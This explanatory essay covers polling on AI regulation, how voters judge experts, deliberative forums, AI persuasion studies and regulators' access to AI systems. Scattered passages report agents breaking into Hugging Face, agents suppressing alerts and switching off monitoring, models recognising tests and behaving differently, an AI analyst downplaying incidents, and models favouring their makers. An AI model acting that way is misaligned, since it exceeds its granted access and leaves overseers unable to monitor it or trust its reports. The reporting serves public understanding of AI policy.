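Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation of AI, but the gap between them depends a lot on the question. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May about regulating AI in coordination with other countries, Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides.

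| Position (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, September) | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers, July–August) | 62% | 57% |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 61% |
| The government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 58% |
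| The US should coordinate with other countries (Fox News, May) | about 60% | about 40% |

The partisan gap is only five points when surveys ask about strict regulation in general, but 22 points when they ask whether the government has done enough, which is partly a question about the Trump administration.

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, even though the parties had nearly swapped positions. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Good Morning America suggests that this may be because a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. That seems right, and it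 probably explains much of the Rutgers result too, since AI itself did not become more favorable to Republicans in under two years.

Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a significant Democratic advantage among voters in the same month. Opinion may be changing, or the two pollsters may have asked different questions.

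Without a settled party line on AI, people may be freer to answer from their own values and experience, but they may also have nothing to keep their answers stable. Party loyalty often stabilizes opinions, though a loyal voter may change views when the party's leader does. Opinions can also last without leaders. John Zaller's best-known book concentrated on opinion shaped by political elites, but he later wrote that it had neglected much of the subject, including durable attitudes such as hatred of taxes. About 8 in 10 Americans say keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important, and that attitude could prove durable too.

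For now, opinions about AI itself seem to vary fairly little by party, unlike opinions about who can be trusted with it. President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, and Republicans were less likely to say AI was moving too fast in the September poll than in the one from May and June. This could be the start of a party line, but the polls used different people and different questions. A good test would follow the same voters as party leaders take opposing positions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a leader's argument can change people's minds.

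### What a poll leaves out

Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition about AI and automation, then gave them a link to the real one. Almost 43% said they would sign, and about 3% did. Some of the others may have disliked putting their name on a public website, but most evidently did not support the petition strongly enough to make a few clicks. In polls, people also rank AI below inflation and the economy as an issue for politicians to deal with, so a candidate who ignores a 66% majority on AI may lose few votes.

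People who fail a quiz about AI can still have reasonable preferences about how it is used. Airline passengers want someone to inspect the engines, though very few could explain how a jet engine works. They know what they stand to lose, and they don't trust airlines to spend enough on safety unless somebody checks. Many views on AI rest on the same kind of knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one person in ten would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job or parole without human supervision, and 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

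Technical knowledge matters more when people choose a remedy. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might support a law that requires the company to correct each false entry. The complaint behind the law would be reasonable, but the company couldn't comply because those entries don't exist.

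## How people form a political position on something they do not understand

Voters who learn how chatbots work are less likely to back a law that requires something impossible, but this knowledge doesn't settle whether a pause in AI development would make AI safer or whether testers could detect a model that hides its aims. Specialists disagree about both questions, and many of them work for companies that would gain or lose from the answers. Voters can't repeat the specialists' experiments, so most have to reach a position on AI policy without checking the technical claims behind it.

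### Why voters don't study

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is often reasonable for voters to stay uninformed, which political scientists call *rational ignorance*. Suppose the better of two AI policies is worth $1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding between them. Finding out which policy is better is then worth a hundredth of a cent. The same person might spend an evening comparing washing machines, because that choice decides which machine they get.

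Reading about a policy is worth more to a voter who cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about is worth $30,000. That would justify a few evenings of reading, but only if the reading led the voter to the better policy. A few evenings won't settle what specialists dispute, so it may be more useful to work out which specialists to believe.

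### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible, and suggests five kinds of evidence:

- how the experts argue, and whether each can answer the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
- what interests or biases might affect their views
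- how often they have been right before

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is, though they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. LeCun has said that an asteroid is more likely to do so.

A layperson can follow much of the argument. Hinton thinks a system with almost any goal will tend to seek more control, because control helps it reach that goal. LeCun replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will give AI systems objectives that keep them obedient. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of what worries Hinton, since the agents were trying to pass a test and sought access that nobody had given them. Whether engineers can prevent this in much more capable systems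 is a technical question, which the layperson again can't judge.

Counting how many experts hold each view doesn't settle the question either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Goldman also points out that extra experts add little if they only repeat someone else's opinion. An outsider can't easily tell how many of these researchers reached their view independently.

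Hinton and LeCun are about equally qualified. Both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, which is a different skill from forecasting how those networks will affect society. LeCun's interests are a slight reason to discount his view, because he worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started an AI company, while Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. However, LeCun may have chosen those jobs because he was already optimistic about AI. Both have made bad predictions. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. LeCun said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but chatbots soon got this right.

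So the tests don't produce a winner. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that the whole approach reliably moves people from uncertainty to a better-justified judgement.

But a voter may not need to decide which expert is right. Someone who thinks LeCun is three times as likely as Hinton to be right, and takes Hinton's lower figure, should put the risk at about a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. The weakness of this calculation is that anyone can sway it by naming a big enough number. Voters can use Goldman's tests to rule out people with no relevant record, though the tests are less useful for choosing between two prizewinners.

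### Voting by who is on which side

Voters can also skip the arguments and look at who supports each side. In 1988, Californians faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform, with insurers, trial lawyers and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backing rival proposals. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters about how they had voted, what they knew about the measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently.

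This is encouraging, but it shows only that the shortcut led people to vote like informed voters, who may themselves have chosen badly. People who had noticed the industry's position may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Voters can use a proposal's backers as a shortcut only if they know who those backers are and what they want. They don't have to like the backers, because support from an industry they distrust is also informative. Lupia adds in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that there must be enough competing endorsers, and that voters do better when they can easily find out where the money comes from.

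AI politics has plenty of endorsements, but they are hard to interpret. Insurers in 1988 had a fairly obvious interest in the outcome, while AI companies have funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. An AI company that endorses a safety law may be worried about the risks, or it may expect the law to hurt smaller rivals more than itself.

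Party is a weak guide too, since many voters trust neither party on AI. President Trump has given Republicans a fairly clear cue on whether federal law should override state AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes a White House framework from March 2026 that would replace state laws with a "minimally burdensome" federal standard. But some prominent conservatives have opposed overriding the states, so Republicans who vote by endorsement still have to choose whose endorsement to follow.

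Shortcuts are therefore likely to work better for a particular bill with known backers than for a general question such as whether AI is moving too fast.

### When a majority knows more than its members

If individual voters are only slightly better than chance at finding the right answer, a large group of them can still be very reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each person has a 55% chance of choosing it independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 are right is

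*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. The answer is about 84%. On average 55.55 people are right, and the number usually falls within about 5 of that, so a wrong majority needs an unusually bad day. With 1,001 voters the figure is about 99.9%.

The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote of 101 people is right only about 16% of the time.

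The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the voters' errors are independent. If 51 of 101 voters take their answer from the same podcast, and the podcast is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time, no matter how the other 50 vote.

Shared misinformation can do the same damage less visibly. Suppose a convincing false story circulates on one issue in five. Each person has a 35% chance of being right on those issues and a 60% chance on the rest, which still averages 55%. A majority vote of 101 people would then be right about 78% of the time. More seriously, a million voters would do hardly any better, because they would be wrong on nearly every issue with a false story. People with non-attitudes do less harm, since their random errors tend to cancel out.

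Many people believe that chatbots look up answers in a database, and a shared error like this could mislead a majority about a particular law. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a given test detects deception, but whether AI should be allowed to decide who gets parole depends partly on what people value.

Discussion makes voters less independent, though it may also make each of them more accurate. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced in discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion then shifted, especially when they justified their views well. If good reasons usually support the correct view, the gain in accuracy makes up for the loss of independence.

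### What happens when people study AI together

Several experiments have given ordinary people the time, information and discussion partners that Downs's voter lacks. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Stanford University ran with Meta in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of the 5,476 who were interested, it invited 3,974 to a weekend of online discussion and kept the others as a control group. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 in the control group completed both surveys.

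Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. They talked in small video groups run by an automated moderator, then questioned panels of experts.

| Before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the accurate definition of how chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
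| Knew what it means when a chatbot hallucinates | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| Thought AI had a positive impact | 77.6% → 81.7% | 56.4% → 61.0% | 65.8% → 74.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% |

Participants learned something about hallucination, which matters for using a chatbot sensibly. But even after a weekend with the experts, more than half of them in every country failed to pick the correct explanation of how chatbots work, though it was in their briefing. If deliberation achieves only this much with willing volunteers, it won't produce an electorate that understands the technology.

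The control group is an imperfect comparison. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group finished its surveys, so the discussion group probably contained more people with a strong interest in the subject. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences. The researchers compare how much each group changed, which accounts for different starting points but not for the chance that more interested people might change their minds more easily.

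Another objection is that a sponsor can shape the outcome by choosing the questions, even when the briefing is balanced. Meta, the sponsor, chose the countries, and the forum's questions covered matters such as whether chatbots should be humanlike or use people's past conversations. None covered whether companies should release chatbots at all, or who should regulate them. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded from the results that the industry could benefit from educating consumers through public-service announcements and advertising. Researchers have begun to study such projects as a group, and The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on why companies commissioned them and what resulted.

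The same doubt applies to a newer forum on AI agents, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part, and the partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to these with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. This position is sensible, and it is also easy for the partners to accept. A month earlier, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed an actual law, Colorado's AI act, including the legal duties of developers.

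A Swiss assembly left more of the agenda to its participants. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, heard back from 734 people and found 177 who were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, so the organisers used a weighted lottery to correct for this when choosing 40 of them. The 40 spent a day learning about AI and then chose the issues themselves. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and long-term funding for research. A university research centre hosted the assembly, so the call for research funding deserves the same suspicion as a company-sponsored forum's support for chatbots.

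Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, likes assemblies but argues that they suit some questions about AI better than others. The Swiss results fit this argument. Participants summed up why AI shouldn't make decisions in their place as "AI, good servant, bad master". 40 thoughtful people are well qualified to make that judgment, but much less qualified to say which test would show that a system is staying within its limits.

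### Learning about AI from AI

Most people will never attend a forum, but many can ask a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how persuasive such conversations can be. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group that chatted about something non-political.

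| Persuader | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI's help | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two studies) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much the partner got wrong.

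Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about people's long-term beliefs, but less so about conversations just before an election, because the effect may not fade before people vote.

These were also paid conversations on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to hold at least ten conversations a week with it, using it for whatever they liked. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point,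 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden arguments failed partly because many people never saw them. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in this group never saw basic income mentioned. But those who did weren't much more persuaded. On a five-point scale, the average effect was 0.05 points for the whole group and about 0.09 for people who saw the argument because of the hidden instruction, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation. This comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. People given the hidden arguments also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

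Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is a smaller danger than many fear. Their conclusion seems right for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but it is less reassuring for someone who asks one whether AI should be regulated. That person has already raised the subject and wants a long, informative answer. Those conditions are much closer to the ones in which Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects, except that an ordinary chatbot has no instruction to persuade.

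An AI model may lean to one side even when no one has instructed it to. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own maker more favourably than stories about other companies. It found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one example, a DeepSeek model was asked whether accusations of improper data harvesting were a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It said no, and called the accusations unsubstantiated claims from a competitor. Any single answer like this could be fair, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of answers, which no user will collect.

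The bias isn't universal. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether naming a company changed models' estimates of the chance that language models will lead to human-level AI by 2035. Naming OpenAI did not change the estimates of two OpenAI models.

A careful user could put the same question to chatbots from rival companies. This guards well against bias toward one company, but it fails if all the models share a bias, just as Condorcet's majority fails when voters rely on the same source. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that they sometimes do. Across 11 models, AI appeared in about three-quarters of general top-five recommendation lists, usually at or near the top, and the models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for comparable jobs outside AI.

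Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* starts from the more hopeful premise that AI's influence is less worrying if it changes people's views in the same way as discussion with other people does. It describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 Americans discussed topics from earlier deliberative forums with one of six models. However, the topics were issues such as tax reform and fossil fuels, in which AI companies have less at stake than they do in AI regulation.

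Listeners can't spot false claims and are impressed by how many claims they hear. Someone who learns about AI from an AI would therefore do well to ignore the length of its argument, pick the one or two claims that would change their mind, and check those in another source.

### Positions that need no technical knowledge

Some positions on AI don't depend on how it works, such as the view that companies should pay for the harm their systems do. Under *strict liability*, an injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Many places have long applied this rule to keepers of dangerous wild animals, so someone bitten by a tiger can get compensation without explaining why it attacked. Applied to AI, the rule would give the company, which knows the most about its model, a reason to find out how dangerous the model is.

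An injured person would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which is harder for a refused loan than for a tiger attack. Liability also works badly for disasters that a company couldn't pay for. If a product has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would close some of this gap, if any insurer would offer it. Fear of lawsuits could also keep useful products off the market, although a product may not be worth selling if the company can't cover the harm it does.

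Precaution is better suited to harms that money can't repair. A precautionary voter holds that if an action might do severe and irreversible damage, uncertainty about the risk is no excuse for going ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of this principle forbid everything, because inaction has risks too. A pause on AI might delay a medical treatment, and the deaths of people waiting for it would also be irreversible. The reply is to reserve precaution for the worst outcomes, such as extinction, that no later policy could reverse. That narrower version makes sense, but the voter still needs some reason to think such an outcome is a real possibility, and so must still decide whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

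Finally, voters can demand that developers prove a system is safe before releasing it. Drug regulation works roughly this way. Regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, sometimes without knowing why a drug works, and patients benefit without reading the trials. The rule also puts the burden of proof on developers, who have the money and access to do the research.

The main difficulty with demanding proof that an AI model is safe is deciding what would count as proof. A drug behaves the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. No model can meet a standard of certainty, so requiring it amounts to a ban, which some supporters may want and others may not have noticed. Requiring only tests that the company designs and runs itself achieves very little. Some standard between these would keep dangerous systems off the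 market and let useful ones through. Voters can ask for such a standard without being able to write it, but somebody else will have to know enough to set it and to tell when a company has failed to meet it.

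## What regulators, courts and outsiders can find out

A regulator needs the right evidence to tell that a company has broken a safety standard. Outsiders may be able to use a model and study its outputs, read the company's internal documents, or examine the model's weights and activations. They can answer different questions with each kind of access, and current laws mostly provide the first two.

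### Outputs, documents and weights

A regulator who can send test applications to the bank's model can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. This takes little effort, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 30,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

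| Access to | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the postcode change the decision? How often does the model make a certain mistake? | Does the model behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test? |
| Internal documents | What did the company know, and who approved the release? | Is there a problem that nobody at the company noticed? |
| Weights and activations | Is the model representing that this is a test? Has it kept knowledge it was supposed to lose? | Why did the company release it anyway? |

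Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much an outsider can learn from a system's outputs. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove some of these cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit, though the cars had passed their laboratory tests. The software recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. The road measurements revealed that something was wrong, but investigators needed documents and testimony to establish that people at Volkswagen had done it on purpose. Other researchers later found the responsible code in the cars' software.

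An AI model that recognises tests has no specific lines of code for doing so that an inspector could find. To get round test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers had to change the model's activations, which nobody can do through a chat window.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much information that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

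An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman known in the case as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency replied that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it produced her score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her showed very good credit.

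In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information she needed. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which other people would get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

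The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the law required so much. The judges answered in February 2025 that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a form she can understand, even if the procedure is complex. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

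Suppose a credit agency gives each person up to 100 points each for age, district and payment history, and rejects anyone whose average is below 60. An applicant with 80, 20 and 70 points averages 56.7 and is rejected. She would learn almost nothing about the reason from the formula (*a* + *d* + *p*) / 3, or from the accurate description "equal weighting", because neither shows that her district score lowered her average the most. If she also had her points for each factor, she could work this out, because the formula is so simple. If the model had billions of weights, a printout of them alongside her data would be useless to her.

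The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a different kind of explanation, one that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the agency could tell the applicant that it would have accepted her if her district had been worth 30 points. She could then argue that her district shouldn't count.

The agency could also choose a more convenient answer. Ten more points for payment history would have been enough too, so it could truthfully tell her to pay her bills more promptly and never mention the district. A regulator who wanted to know about the district would have to ask about it.

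CK's good score also raised the question of whether an explanation is true. The judges held that the agency must explain any difference between the score it sent her and the assessment behind the refusal. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Someone outside the company can therefore check the explanation, even if the applicant can't. The judges also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

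This is a sensible standard, and close to what Zerilli and his co-authors recommended. It requires the kind of reason a good loan officer would give, and it lets a court check that the reason is real. It is less clear how a company could state the "principles" of a large neural network, since its own engineers may not know them. The company can still rerun the decision with different data, or use a simpler model.

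The main weakness is slow enforcement. CK had already won in 2019, and more than five years later the case went back to a court in Vienna to apply the ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. The right also covers only fully automated decisions, although the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the lender relies on it heavily.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

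The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives people a wider right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask for one even if a human made the final decision using the AI system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, points out that the organisation using the system owes the explanation, so an applicant refused by a bank would ask the bank, not the company that built its model. The bank would have to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

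In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports was in force by late July. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must let people know they are AI, and people who publish deepfakes must label them |
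| 2 December 2026 | AI generators that were on sale before August must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Makers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems must meet the Act's main safety and documentation duties |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties apply to high-risk systems built into products |

*EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives December 2026 as the deadline for marking AI-generated content. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duties on chatbots and deepfakes were not postponed. Under these duties, people learn that they are dealing with AI, which is useful, but not why it produced what it did.

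Credit scoring counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), so people in CK's position will eventually benefit from the stricter duties. It is unclear whether they can already use Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the amendment postponed only particular duties and categories of system. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amendment also postponed the duty on builders to give the bank the information it would need for an explanation. Until December 2027, an applicant would probably do better to rely on the GDPR and CK's case.

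For general-purpose models, the Act gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* dates the Office's full enforcement role to 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents from a company and evaluate a model itself, using "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A language model's source code is short and explains little, because what the model learned is in the weights. "Technical means" could reasonably also cover weights and activations, but a company might dispute this. Companies that refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

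### Reports, subpoenas and a lawsuit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether or not a model made the decision. The main disclosure rules for the most powerful AI models are state laws. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Another California law, in force since the same month, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. New York has passed a similar safety law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

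A law's definition of an incident strongly affects what public authorities learn. Under the California act, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report such an attack.

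The federal government has relied on other powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The week before, a new federal task force had announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission later ordered Anthropic executives to testify.

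The FTC can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. It can check a company's safety claims to customers against the company's own records without understanding how the model works internally. It would have more trouble acting against a company that described a dangerous model honestly, unless it could show that the model injured consumers in a way they couldn't avoid.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the case gives a rare indication of how much a company can withhold from the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, public reports covered at most a third of the cases. The two figures might partly reflect different definitions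 of an incident, which a court could resolve.

Even California's lawyers say they got very little from OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the general picture. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who calls the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and objects that every major AI company faces the same problem. The state announced its subpoena less than seven weeks before it sued, so part of the dispute may be about how quickly a company can be expected to produce such records.

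California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state doesn't try to explain why the agents attacked, so it needs emails, risk assessments and testimony from the people who approved the tests, rather than the models' activations. METR's investigation didn't address whether the attack was foreseeable, and METR had no power to compel answers, as a court does.

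But a subpoena can't produce a record that doesn't exist. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it. In September, it began publishing incident reports under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, it classed two further incidents as critical, which it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Boone also reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI found that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents can do that, the company's files may be missing the events an investigator wants to know about.

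### Inspectors inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Nuclear power is a useful precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They have offices on site and can walk around unannounced. The commission moves them to another plant after some years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect. A resident inspector at an AI company could notice that a team had paused its tests, ask why, and read the discussion about restarting them. METR's investigators had only short visits and had to request each set of records.

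Nuclear inspectors understand reactors, but it isn't obvious who would staff an equivalent inspectorate for AI. In 2025, the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff that year and a budget of about £66 million. It is one of the most expert public bodies in the field, but it isn't a regulator and has little power to compel companies, so it generally relies on their agreement to test models before release. The FTC has roughly 1,100 to 1,300 employees for all its work, which ranges from reviewing mergers to enforcing price disclosure rules for funeral homes. The AI Office and the FTC have more power to compel companies than the institute does, but fewer technical specialists.

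The amount of material is a bigger problem than it appears from these numbers. Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts, which no regulator could hire enough people to read. Any regulator will have to use AI to read the records. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, makes this a principle in UNU's *Rational Opacity*, arguing that AI powerful enough to make important decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. It probably is powerful enough, but METR found that its AI analyst tended to play down what the attacking agents had done. A regulator could at least use a model from a different company and plant some known incidents in the transcripts to see how many the model finds.

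### What companies disclose about themselves

Companies also publish a lot of information without a subpoena. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal where their training data came from or how they enforce their rules for users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

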